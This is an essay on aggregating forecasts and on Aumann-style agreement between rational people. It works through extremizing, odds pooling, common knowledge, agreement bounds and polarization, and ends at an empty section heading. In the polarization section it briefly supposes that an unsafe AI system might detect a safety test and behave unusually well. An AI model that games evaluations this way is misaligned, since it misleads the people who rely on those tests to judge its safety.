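Choosing the factor is difficult. Neyman works out the best combination for n forecasters who have a prior of 50% and receive normally distributed signals. If the signals are equally informative and every pair has correlation ρ given the outcome, the best combination is the average log-odds multiplied by n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This factor matches Clemen and Winkler's formula, so it equals the number of independent forecasters who would together provide as much information as the panel.

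Suppose ten forecasters all say 70%. The right combined forecast is 98.9% if ρ is 0.1, 82% if ρ is 0.5, and 74% if ρ is 0.8. The statistician Robert Winkler pointed out this sensitivity to dependence in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981). An organizer can estimate the factor from past questions, but has to assume that forecasters share about as much evidence on the new question as on the old ones. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this extra free parameter as a reason for skepticism.

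Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. It leaves 50% unchanged, so it doesn't help the three analysts, and it lowers every small probability. With a factor of 2, a combined forecast of 1% becomes 0.01%, which could be a terrible mistake if the event is a catastrophe. Suppose three forecasters share a baseline of 0.1%, and each then finds independent alarming evidence that raises their own forecast to 1%. Full pooling gives 51%. If they instead shared a baseline of 5%, and each found independent reassuring evidence that lowered their forecast to 1%, full pooling would give 0.04%. Extremizing moves the forecast in the right direction only in the second case.

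The correct push is away from the shared baseline, which is the forecast that the prior and the shared evidence support together. In log-odds, when the private evidence is independent,

full pooling = baseline + n × (average − baseline)

For the analysts, the baseline is 33% and the average is 50%, so the formula gives 80%.

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, come close to this by pushing forecasts away from the "marginal mean", which for a yes-or-no event is its probability before anyone looks at evidence about the particular case. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* similarly defines extremizing as a push away from a prior probability. This works if the forecasters share only the prior, but the push is too strong if they also share evidence. Pushing the analysts' forecast away from their prior of 20%, instead of the baseline of 33%, gives 94% again,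 because it counts the newspaper story three times.

When the baseline is more extreme than the average, the combined forecast should move toward 50%, as it did in the alarming case. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this "anti-extremizing" and examines when it is appropriate.

The right extremizing factor also changes once forecasters talk. If the analysts tell each other what the legislators said, each moves to 80%. They then have no private evidence left, so extremizing their average would count the same conversations again.

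### Multiplying the odds

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how one person should respond to another's opinion. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose multiplying the two people's odds. Suppose two people watch a horse race and each is 80% confident that horse A won, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under this rule, once they share their opinions, each should have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

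The rule treats the other person's forecast as evidence with a likelihood ratio equal to their odds. In the horse race, it assumes that the other person is four times as likely to say 80% if A won as if A lost. Easwaran and colleagues recommend the simple rule for people who have completely independent evidence and are equally reliable in responding to it.

A forecast of 50% has odds of 1, so under this rule it counts as no evidence. The three analysts stay at 50%, and two people who both say 1% drop to 0.01%, as they do with extremizing.

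Easwaran and colleagues therefore modify the rule for people with shared background knowledge. Three friends in Southern California want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. It is sunny there 80% of the time, none of them has seen a weather report, and all three say 80%. Multiplying their odds gives 64, or 98%, although nobody has learned anything. The modified rule divides by the shared odds n − 1 times:

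combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) / (baseline odds)ⁿ⁻¹

In odds, the full-pooling formula gives 64/4², or 4, for the friends, so they stay at 80%. For the analysts it gives 1/(1/2)², which is also 4, so they move up to 80%.

This method is exactly right for people who agree on a probability, gather evidence independently and then report back. Few real panels work like this. If two people start from different baselines, one who knows the other's baseline can still divide it out. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, show that if they don't know each other's baselines, multiplying combines their starting opinions as well as their evidence. That may be acceptable if they respect each other's judgment, but it isn't the same as learning what the other person saw.

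Pettigrew and Weisberg also point out a case where multiplying odds gives a poor answer even though the evidence comes from separate experiments. Suppose two people have a coin of unknown bias and initially consider every bias equally likely. Each flips it 20 times in private and gets 15 heads, so each gives the next flip a 73% chance of heads. Multiplying their odds gives 88%. But someone who had seen all 40 flips, with 30 heads, would say 74%, which is very close to the 73% average of the two forecasts.

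The flips are independent if we know the coin's bias, but not if we know only how the next flip lands. With more evidence, the two people learn more about the coin, but the next flip is still random. If they instead report how likely they think each possible bias is, multiplying those probabilities and rescaling them combines their evidence exactly.

Suppose two people forecasting an AI catastrophe have separate evidence about how hard AI systems are to control. Both have learned something about how dangerous the technology is, but whether a disaster follows may also depend on accidents and political decisions that neither can foresee. To the extent that it does, multiplying their odds would make the combined forecast too confident.

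### Asking forecasters to predict each other

The organizer of a panel usually doesn't know the shared baseline, but the forecasters can help estimate it. Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking each person for a forecast and for a prediction of the others' average forecast.

Suppose the analysts know that every legislator will be either encouraging, with a likelihood ratio of 2, or discouraging, with a ratio of 1/2. An analyst who is at 50% after one encouraging conversation thinks the next legislator is equally likely to be either. She expects each of the other analysts to end up at 50% or 20%, for an average of 35%. If all three analysts talked to different legislators and all were encouraged, each says 50% but predicts that the others will say 35% on average. Their private evidence was more favorable than they expected,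 so the answer should be above 50%. If they had all talked to the same legislator, and knew it, each would correctly predict that the others would say 50%, and the average would need no correction.

Palley and Soll's method moves the average forecast away from the average prediction of what others would forecast. In its simplest form, it moves the average by the gap between the two, which gives 65% here. One could also use the predicted 35% to estimate the baseline in the full-pooling formula, which gives 78%, close to the correct 80%.

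A related method works for questions where people choose an answer. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) illustrate it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the method selects it for being "surprisingly popular". In 2004, Prelec used the same idea to reward honest responses to questions whose answers nobody can check. Neyman illustrates this problem with the warming of the Earth over the 21st century.

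These methods require people to know which of their evidence others have. Suppose the three analysts all talked to the same legislator, but each believes they were the only one. They will again predict 35%, and the correction will move them to 65% or 78% when they should have stayed at 50%.

People must also predict the other forecasts from what they think others know. On AI risk, many people can look those forecasts up instead. Someone who has read Geoffrey Hinton's published figure can predict his answer perfectly without knowing how much of his evidence they share.

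## Aumann's theorem and agreement by exchanging numbers

A forecaster who learns another's probability can treat it as evidence and revise their own. The other can then revise in response, and the two can keep exchanging probabilities this way. If both reason perfectly and started from the same prior, they end up with the same probability, even if they never share their evidence. But that probability isn't always the one their combined evidence supports.

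A card game shows how this works. A dealer draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, all equally likely. Alice and Bob each want to know the probability that the card is a 3 or a 4. The dealer tells Alice whether the card is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and tells Bob whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both know these rules, but neither hears the other's hint.

Suppose the card is the 1. Alice knows it is a 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3. Bob knows it is a 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2. The arithmetic mean is 5/12, or about 42%.

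### What Aumann proved

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) describes situations like this with a set of *states*, which are the ways the world might be. Here the states are the nine cards. Both people start from a *common prior*, which gives each state a probability. Each person also has an *information partition*, which divides the states into cells that don't overlap, and learns only which cell contains the true state. Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}.

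A person knows a fact if it holds in every state in their cell. When the card is the 1, Alice knows that Bob's probability is 1/2, because Bob is in the same cell whether the card is the 1, 2 or 3. Bob also knows that Alice's probability is 1/3. She would say 1/3 if the card were the 1, 2 or 3, and also if it were the 4, since one of the three cards in {4, 5, 6} is a winner.

So each knows the other's number before anyone speaks, and they still disagree. Aumann gives a similar example with four states to show that knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough for agreement. The probabilities have to be common knowledge, and here they aren't, because Bob thinks the card might be the 4. If it were, Alice would think it might be a 5 or 6, and she wouldn't know whether Bob's number was 1/2 or 0.

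We can find what is common knowledge by starting with Alice's cell and adding every cell of Bob's that overlaps it. We then add every cell of Alice's that overlaps the result, and keep alternating until the set stops growing. A fact is common knowledge if it holds everywhere in the final set. In the card game, the set grows from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 3, 4}, then to the cards up to 6, up to 8, and finally all nine. Alice would say 0 if the card were a 7, so her 1/3 is not common knowledge.

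Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one gives an event A probability q₁ and the other gives it q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

The proof is short. Let M be the final set from the procedure above. It consists of whole cells of Alice's. Since q₁ is common knowledge, Alice would give A the probability q₁ in every one of those cells, so for each cell C

P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C)

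Adding up these equations for all of Alice's cells in M gives

P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M)

M is also a union of Bob's cells, so the same argument gives P(A and M) = q₂ × P(M). Therefore q₁ and q₂ both equal P(A and M)/P(M), the probability that someone who knew only what is common knowledge would assign to A.

If Alice would say 30% whichever of her cells she was in, then 30% is also the right answer for all of those cells together. If Bob would always say 40%, then 40% would have to be the right answer for the same set of states, which is impossible because he and Alice share one prior.

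Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the right framework. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they read it as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

The proof also relies on assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. Lederman examines four of them in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Two of these are that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share and that they have common knowledge that both update it by Bayes' rule.

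### Taking turns

Aumann's theorem applies once two people's probabilities are common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two people can reach that point by announcing their probabilities in turn. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different probability.

This is the conversation when the card is the 1:

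| Announcement | Cards it rules out | Cards left for someone who hears only the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would say 0 | 1–6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would say 0 | 1–4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would now say 1 | 1–3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | None | 1–3 |

Alice says 1/3 twice, but her second announcement gives Bob new information. If the card were the 4, she would have learned from Bob's 1/2 that it wasn't a 5 or 6, and she would have become certain of a win. She repeats 1/3 instead, so Bob can rule out the 4. That leaves him with the same three possible cards as Alice, and he moves from 1/2 to 1/3. If Bob had spoken first, the conversation would have been one announcement shorter.

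Alice and Bob learn nothing new about the card from the first two announcements. Bob already knew it wasn't a 7, 8 or 9, and Alice already knew it wasn't a 5 or 6. But the announcements make these facts common knowledge, and Bob needs that to interpret Alice's second announcement of 1/3.

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explains the idea with a well-known puzzle. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. A teacher says that at least one forehead is muddy, which both children can already see, and asks whether they know if their own is. Neither does. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have known at once, so both know when the teacher asks again.

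The average of 5/12 is wrong in the card game because Alice's hint already includes all the information in Bob's. Someone who heard both hints would still be left with cards 1, 2 and 3 as possibilities and would say 1/3.

If the card is the 4 instead, Alice and Bob start with the same numbers as before, 1/3 and 1/2. But after Bob's announcement Alice knows that the card is the 4, so she says 1 and Bob agrees. No formula applied to the two opening numbers can give 1/3 in one case and 1 in the other. The best answer it could give is 1/2, because the opening numbers only narrow the card down to 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of those four cards win. Over these four cards, the conversation leads to an average Brier score of 0.167. Answering 1/2 every time would score 0.25, and averaging the two opening numbers, which gives 5/12, would score 0.257.

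With a finite number of states, such a conversation always ends in agreement. Each announcement either rules out some states or changes nothing, and there are only finitely many states to rule out. Once no further announcement would change anything, both probabilities are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

The conversation may take longer when people can't infer the evidence behind each other's numbers. In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias and start out considering every bias equally likely. Each flips it once in private. One gets heads and the other gets tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next flip are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other flipped once, each can infer the other's result from the number, and both move to 1/2 right away.

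Now suppose that each flipped the coin four times, one getting three heads and the other three tails. Neither knows how many flips the other had. They again say 2/3 and 1/3. But 2/3 could come from one head in one flip or three heads in four, so each may give their own flips more weight than the other's. They may still disagree after this exchange and have to exchange numbers again.

### Strange conversations between rational people

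It is hard to tell from a transcript whether two people are reasoning this way. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case where two people each say 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4. Each repeated 1/4 rules out some states in which the speaker would have become certain, until one person has ruled out enough to change their mind. So two people who state the same number may still change their estimates, because the number may not be common knowledge yet.

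In another of their cases, one person says 3/4 and the other says 1/4. They repeat these numbers, and then the second person abruptly switches to 3/4. Such a standoff can last for any number of rounds.

Almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The only exception is that if one person says 0 or 1, the other has to agree immediately. The proof works backward from a situation where the two already agree on the last number, adding possible states of the world that produce each earlier announcement. Months of stated disagreement, as in the XPT, therefore wouldn't by themselves prove that anyone was irrational.

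Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, uses a result by the economist Robin Hanson about how listeners should respond on average over many conversations. Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice says 90%. According to Aaronson, Alice should expect Bob's reply to be 90% on average, not a polite move to 10% or 15%. Any one reply might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else Bob knows.

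This is slightly too strong as a claim about what Alice herself should expect. In the card game, when Alice is in {1, 2, 3} and opens with 1/3, she knows that Bob will answer 1/2. The result holds across all the cases where she would give the same number. She opens with 1/3 for cards 1 to 6, and Bob answers 1/2 for four of them and 0 for the other two, so his answers average 1/3.

If people were ideal reasoners with a common prior, listeners would on average move all the way to the number they had just heard. Political arguments give reason to suspect that real listeners don't.

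### How many messages it takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that the conversation eventually ends in agreement, but their result left open whether it could take longer than a human lifetime. Aaronson proved that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement has a limit that doesn't depend on how much the two people know. He had initially suspected that honest, rational people could keep disagreeing because reaching agreement would take too long.

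Suppose we want Alice's and Bob's probabilities to be within ε of each other, with a chance of at most δ that they aren't. If they take turns announcing their probabilities, they need at most

1/(δε²)

messages. For a fixed δ, this is on the order of 1/ε².

The proof follows the average square of the latest probability, taken over all the states. Call the speaker's probability a and the listener's updated probability b. Since b averages out to a across all the cases where the speaker says a,

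average of b² − average of a² = average of (b − a)²

In the card game, the average square of the announced probability is 2/27 for Alice's first announcement, 3/27 for Bob's reply and 4/27 for Alice's second announcement. It then stays at 4/27 because they agree. In general, as long as their probabilities differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1 because no probability does, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

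| Probabilities within | Chance of failure at most | Messages needed at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percentage points | 25% | 64 |
| 10 percentage points | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 5% | 200,000 |

Aaronson remarks that the world would be very different if an hour's conversation could bring any two people as close on a question about sea-level rise as the first row describes. Nobody would have a conversation as long as the one in the last row. But these are upper limits, and the card game took four messages.

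Aaronson constructs a question where each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so Alice and Bob need close to 1/ε² messages. They could settle the same question with two short messages by sending deliberately noisy summaries of their evidence instead of their probabilities.

People don't need to state exact numbers. They can say only whether their probability is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with the probability an outsider would have after hearing the conversation so far. The number of messages is still on the order of 1/(δε²), although the limit in Aaronson's proof is about 3,000 times as large.

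The bound is less impressive for rare events, because it measures agreement in percentage points. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, at 0.12% and 20%, would already agree by the standard in the first row. Forecasters at 0.12% and 1% would agree even by the standard in the last row. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, illustrate this problem with a catastrophe to which one person assigns a probability of one in ten billion and another person assigns one in a hundred. They extend Aaronson's result to other measures of distance, including one that counts this as a large disagreement, and the bound still doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

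Even a few messages can also require enormous computation. To interpret a number correctly, Bob has to work out every situation in which Alice would have said it, given the conversation so far. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power could imitate this, but the time his method needs grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion for the second row of the table. He concedes that the procedure isn't practical, but the time, like the number of messages, doesn't grow with the amount the two people know. He concludes that complexity is a smaller barrier to agreement than it seems, and that differences in priors deserve more attention.

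### Agreeing without learning anything

Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and they want the probability that the two coins match. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 1/2. She would also have said 1/2 if she had seen tails, so Bob learns nothing from her announcement. He says 1/2 for the same reason, and neither learns anything however many times they repeat their numbers.

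The two forecasters satisfy Aumann's theorem, since their probabilities are equal and common knowledge. But if either said "my coin is heads", the other would know the answer. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this a false consensus. Neyman's example of the two party leaders has the same structure, so exchanging more numbers wouldn't help there either.

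Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call it "rare" for exchanging probabilities to give a different answer from exchanging evidence. They found that for almost every possible prior, people reach the fully informed answer in a single step. In the coin example, suppose Bob's coin lands heads 51% of the time. Alice now says 51% if she saw heads and 49% if she saw tails, so Bob can infer her coin from her number and reply with 0% or 100%.

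This is true, but only if Alice reports an exact number and Bob knows exactly how to decode it. If she rounds to the nearest 5%, she says 50% whether her estimate is 49% or 51%, and the false consensus returns. Forecasters often round, and nobody could work out what a colleague had read from a difference that small. I would be surprised if this method worked even with two statisticians.

### When agreement implies accuracy

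Agreement is misleading in the two-coin example because neither coin is informative without the other. Agreement is a better sign when people's evidence doesn't depend on each other's in this way.

Kong and Schoenebeck proved that false consensus can't happen if everyone's evidence is independent given the outcome. The three analysts in the earlier example, who each talked to a different legislator about a bill, meet this condition once the newspaper story is included in their shared starting point of 33%. The first analyst says 50%, from which the others can infer that her conversation had a likelihood ratio of 2. The second adds the evidence from his own conversation and says 67%. The third does the same and says 80%, which is the probability based on all their evidence. The first two then move to 80%. This works only because all three agree on the starting point and know that they talked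 to different legislators.

The two coins fail the condition. They are independent at first, but if we know that they match, seeing one tells us the other.

Kong and Schoenebeck also cover people who have nearly finished exchanging numbers. They measure evidence in bits, by how much they expect it to reduce uncertainty about the outcome. A yes-or-no question with 50–50 odds has one bit of uncertainty. If each person's remaining private evidence is worth at most ε bits alone, then n people together hold at most nε bits that the conversation hasn't revealed. For ten people with at most 0.01 bits each, that is at most 0.1 bits. This bound fails for the coins, because each person's evidence is worth zero bits alone but the two together are worth a full bit.

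Frongillo and colleagues use a different condition, called "rectangle substitutes". Alice's evidence must reduce the expected squared error of Bob, who has his own evidence, by no more than it reduces that of an outsider who has only heard the conversation. This must hold however far the conversation has narrowed down what Alice and Bob might have seen. The coin example fails this condition because learning what Alice saw cuts Bob's expected squared error from 0.25 to zero but doesn't help the outsider at all.

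Under this condition, any conversation that brings Alice's and Bob's estimates close to each other also brings them close to the fully pooled answer. If a quarter of the average squared difference between their estimates is at most ε, each estimate's average squared distance from the pooled answer is at most 10ε^(1/3). If the evidence violates the condition slightly, this limit rises by the amount of the violation.

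The guarantee is weak. Alice's and Bob's forecasts would need a typical difference of about 0.006 percentage points to guarantee a typical distance of at most 10 percentage points from the pooled answer. Most cases should be much better than this worst case, but two forecasters who both say "about 5%" can't conclude from the theorem that they have pooled their evidence.

Agreement can also be accurate when these conditions fail. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two coins and want the probability that both landed heads. Alice's coin is still more useful to Bob than to someone who has seen neither. But she says 1/2 if she saw heads and 0 if she saw tails, so Bob can tell from her number how her coin landed.

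### Agreement without a common prior

All these results assume perfect Bayesian reasoners who share a prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a condition that an ordinary computer program can meet.

The main example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has data on far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each new patient, the model gives a probability, the doctor responds with another, and they alternate until the two numbers are within ε of each other. Then the outcome is revealed to both, and they move on to the next case.

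Collina and colleagues require each side to be *conversation-calibrated*. For example, among all the cases where the doctor said 60% in the second round and the model answered 40% in the third, the event should happen 40% of the time. The same must be true for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the doctor's answers to the model. Each side has to account only for its own number and the one it is answering, not for the whole conversation.

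This is enough to ensure that disagreements eventually end. In the cases above, the doctor's 60% has an average squared error of 0.28, compared with 0.24 for the model's 40%. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between them. Every reply that differs from the previous number by more than ε therefore reduces the average squared error by more than ε², and the error can't fall below zero.

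Over a long enough series of cases, the two sides agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of the cases. This bound matches Aaronson's but requires much weaker assumptions. The two sides' final numbers are also more accurate than either side's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger improvements. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that meets the condition, whoever is on the other side. In another version, the doctor only has to name the best treatment at each step, without giving any probabilities.

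Conversation calibration doesn't prevent false consensus. If Alice and Bob each flipped a new coin every day and forecast whether the two coins matched, both could say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated, since the coins match on half of all days. They would agree immediately and never become more accurate.

The method also depends on feedback. The doctor's and the model's numbers can be corrected against patients' outcomes over hundreds of cases, which isn't possible for forecasts of human extinction.

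## When reasonable people can stay apart after sharing evidence

By Aumann's theorem, ideal reasoners with a common prior can't disagree once their opinions are common knowledge. Real people often do, so in each case at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. They may not be reporting honestly, their opinions may not be common knowledge, they may not update by Bayes' rule, or they may have started from different priors. The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people should still mostly agree when honesty, common knowledge and Bayesian updating hold only roughly. Dropping the assumption of a common prior makes a big difference.

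### Which assumptions matter

Suppose Mary thinks there is a 5% chance that John is lying or that she misheard him. Her estimate is then a weighted average, with 95% of the weight on what she would believe if he were honest and she had heard him correctly, so her doubt can move her estimate by at most 5 percentage points. That is a small change on a question where both of their estimates are near 50%, but for extinction from AI it could move her estimate from 0.1% to 5%.

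Common knowledge can also be vaguer than in Aumann's version. According to Cowen and Hanson, if John and Mary have common knowledge that his estimate is at least as high as hers, the two estimates must be equal.

People also need to know that they share a prior, as Lederman points out. Suppose Alice says 30% and Bob says 40%, and the difference comes entirely from their evidence. If each wrongly thinks the other just started from a strange prior, neither will learn anything from the other's number, so they can keep disagreeing even after the numbers are common knowledge.

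Nobody updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, but Cowen and Hanson think a "rational core" would be enough for people to reach agreement. They compare it to a chief executive who knows that the staff are biased and corrects for their bias before making a statement. Real people seem to lack even this. Ideal listeners would on average move all the way to the number they just heard, but real listeners predictably stop short of it.

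Disagreements that come from different priors are harder to resolve. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and another at 20%, and they differ only in their priors. Both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of catastrophe. The first moves to 55% and the second to 99.6%. Their odds still differ by a factor of about 200, as they did before the evidence. Exchanging probabilities won't help either, since each already knows why the other disagrees.

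### Can rational people have different priors?

Cowen and Hanson call this question controversial and ask the easier question of whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others. They call a disagreement dishonest if it comes mainly from people breaking those standards, even if no one lies.

Cowen and Hanson suspect that most disagreements come from people's high opinion of their own reasoning. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten sociologists. If John and Mary each start out believing that they reason better, each can blame any disagreement on the other's mistakes. Yet people object to this kind of bias in others, for example when a judge stays on a case he has an interest in. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude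 that typical disagreements are dishonest and that self-deception keeps people from noticing.

This account is plausible for arguments about politics but less convincing for forecasters with good track records, who have evidence that they reason well.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists treat probabilities so differently from utilities, which measure how much a person values each outcome. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice, both are derived separately for each person. Economists accept that people have different utilities, but usually assume that people share a prior. In a passage that Lederman quotes, Morris also uses Aumann's theorem to argue against this assumption. He says that apparently rational people often disagree in public, so an assumption that rules this out will miss something important about the world. Lederman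 replies that a common prior doesn't rule out such disagreement by itself, because people might not know that they share one.

The problem with allowing any prior is that it allows almost any belief, since evidence rarely settles a question with certainty. One person could put the probability of extinction from AI at 99.99% and another at one in a billion, and neither would be making a mistake. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, complain that models with different priors impose "virtually no discipline" on how people's beliefs are related. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, inspired by Morris, denies that "anything can happen" without a common prior.

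Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers a different argument for common priors, based on where priors come from. Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one gives an 80% probability that the universe is infinite and the other gives 30%. They attribute the difference to their priors. Hanson asks the first astronomer to imagine not yet knowing which prior each of them would get. To be consistent, she should think:

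- If I get the 80% prior and he gets the 30% prior, the probability that the universe is infinite is 80%.
- If we get each other's priors, the probability is 30%.

These can both be true only if which astronomer got which prior is evidence about the size of the universe. If the priors came from something like genes for optimism, it isn't, because genes don't depend on the size of the universe and either astronomer could have inherited the optimistic ones. So the first astronomer must either give up her prior or believe that its source was more reliable than the source of his.

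Someone who thinks of priors as personal, like utilities, can reject Hanson's consistency requirement. The argument also doesn't establish which prior the astronomers should share. But it challenges anyone who defends a forecast by saying "I just have a different prior", because they should be able to explain why theirs is more likely to be right. A better education might be a good reason, although Hanson would count what a person learned from it as information and not as part of the prior.

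### When the same evidence pushes people apart

Two people can start with the same probability, see the same evidence and end up disagreeing. Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is safe, and it then gets a perfect score on a safety test. Alice thinks a safe system would have a 90% chance of a perfect score and an unsafe one a 60% chance. Bob thinks a safe system would have only a 30% chance, because it would probably make some innocent mistakes. He gives an unsafe system a 90% chance, because it might detect the test and behave unusually well.

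Alice's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which moves her to 60%. Bob's is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, which moves him to 25%. If the system gets another perfect score on an independent test, Alice moves to 69% and Bob to 10%.

This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem. Alice and Bob gave the same probability that the system was safe, but a common prior in Aumann's sense also includes expectations about how well safe and unsafe systems do on the test, and they disagreed about that from the start. They could narrow this disagreement by running the test on systems they know are unsafe, since Alice expects 60% of these to get perfect scores and Bob expects 90%.

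In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) study when reasonable people can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. In one of their examples, two spectators see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other concludes that Jones is, because they made different assumptions about who is playing white.

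People can even move apart when they agree on exactly how reliable the evidence is. Jern and colleagues describe two doctors whose patient has one of four diseases. Diseases A1 and A2 need one treatment, and B1 and B2 need another. (The names are simplified here.) The doctors agree that a test names the correct disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. They start with different probabilities for the diseases, and then see one test result that says A1 and another that says B1:

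| | A1 | A2 | B2 | B1 | Type B before tests | Type B after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 5% | 30% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 82% |
| Second doctor | 40% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 35% | 18% |

The tests can't both be right. The first doctor thinks B1 is much more likely than A1, so she treats the A1 result as a probable error and becomes more confident that the disease is type B. The second doctor does the opposite, and both have used Bayes' rule correctly.

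The doctors could not move in opposite directions if the test distinguished only between type A and type B and they agreed on its accuracy, because any result would favor the same type for both of them. People who agree on how the evidence works can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as which disease within each type is more likely.

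A 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper may have a similar explanation. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. Psychologists have usually called this irrational. Jern and colleagues show that it could be rational if people on each side thought that most experts disagreed with them and that this might bias the research. With their illustrative numbers, a supporter's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and an opponent's falls from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned this way.

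Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a version of the disease problem. In some cases, the background statistics implied that one of two conflicting test results was probably wrong, so participants should have become more confident in their first diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group whose two results should have canceled out. Without the extra question, the most common response was to become less confident, which was wrong. The researchers describe the findings as "qualified support" for their account.

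Their models also can't explain predictable polarization. Before the tests, the first doctor must expect her probability to stay at 65% on average. If she could predict that the results would make her more confident, she should already be more confident. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning it isn't obvious how a rational person should respond to it.

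### Disagreeing after unlimited evidence

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even slight doubt about how evidence relates to the truth can keep people from ever agreeing, however much evidence they share. Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth any chance at all will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative, but his argument assumes that people know how the evidence relates to the truth.

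Suppose Alice and Bob watch an endless series of signals, each either red or blue, to learn whether a hypothesis is true. Alice initially gives the hypothesis a probability of 1/3, and Bob gives it 2/3. Alice is almost certain that very close to 70% of the signals will be red if the hypothesis is true, and 30% if it is false. Bob is almost certain that the figures are 71% and 29%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals are uninformative, in which case any percentage is possible.

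In the long run, 70% of the signals are red. Alice concludes that the hypothesis is true. Bob expected 71% or 29%, and with unlimited data the difference can't be due to chance, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and keeps his probability at 2/3. If the figure had been 71%, Bob would have become certain and Alice would have stayed at 1/3. Whatever the percentage, they end up at least 1/3 apart. They know this in advance, since each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

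Evidence can be so surprising that it makes people doubt its source, though throwing out all the data over one percentage point seems silly, and most people wouldn't do it. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

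Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any standard model in which people are sure how to interpret the signals, adding some vanishingly small doubt about the interpretation leads to lasting disagreement, though some kinds of doubt don't. In one of their main examples, people still end up agreeing if their probabilities for surprising percentages fall off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but may not if they fall off slowly.

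Alice and Bob both come to expect 70% of future signals to be red, and they disagree only about what this means. Similarly, two forecasters could make identical predictions about AI capabilities for years and still disagree about whether those capabilities will lead to a catastrophe.

### What equals should do when they disagree

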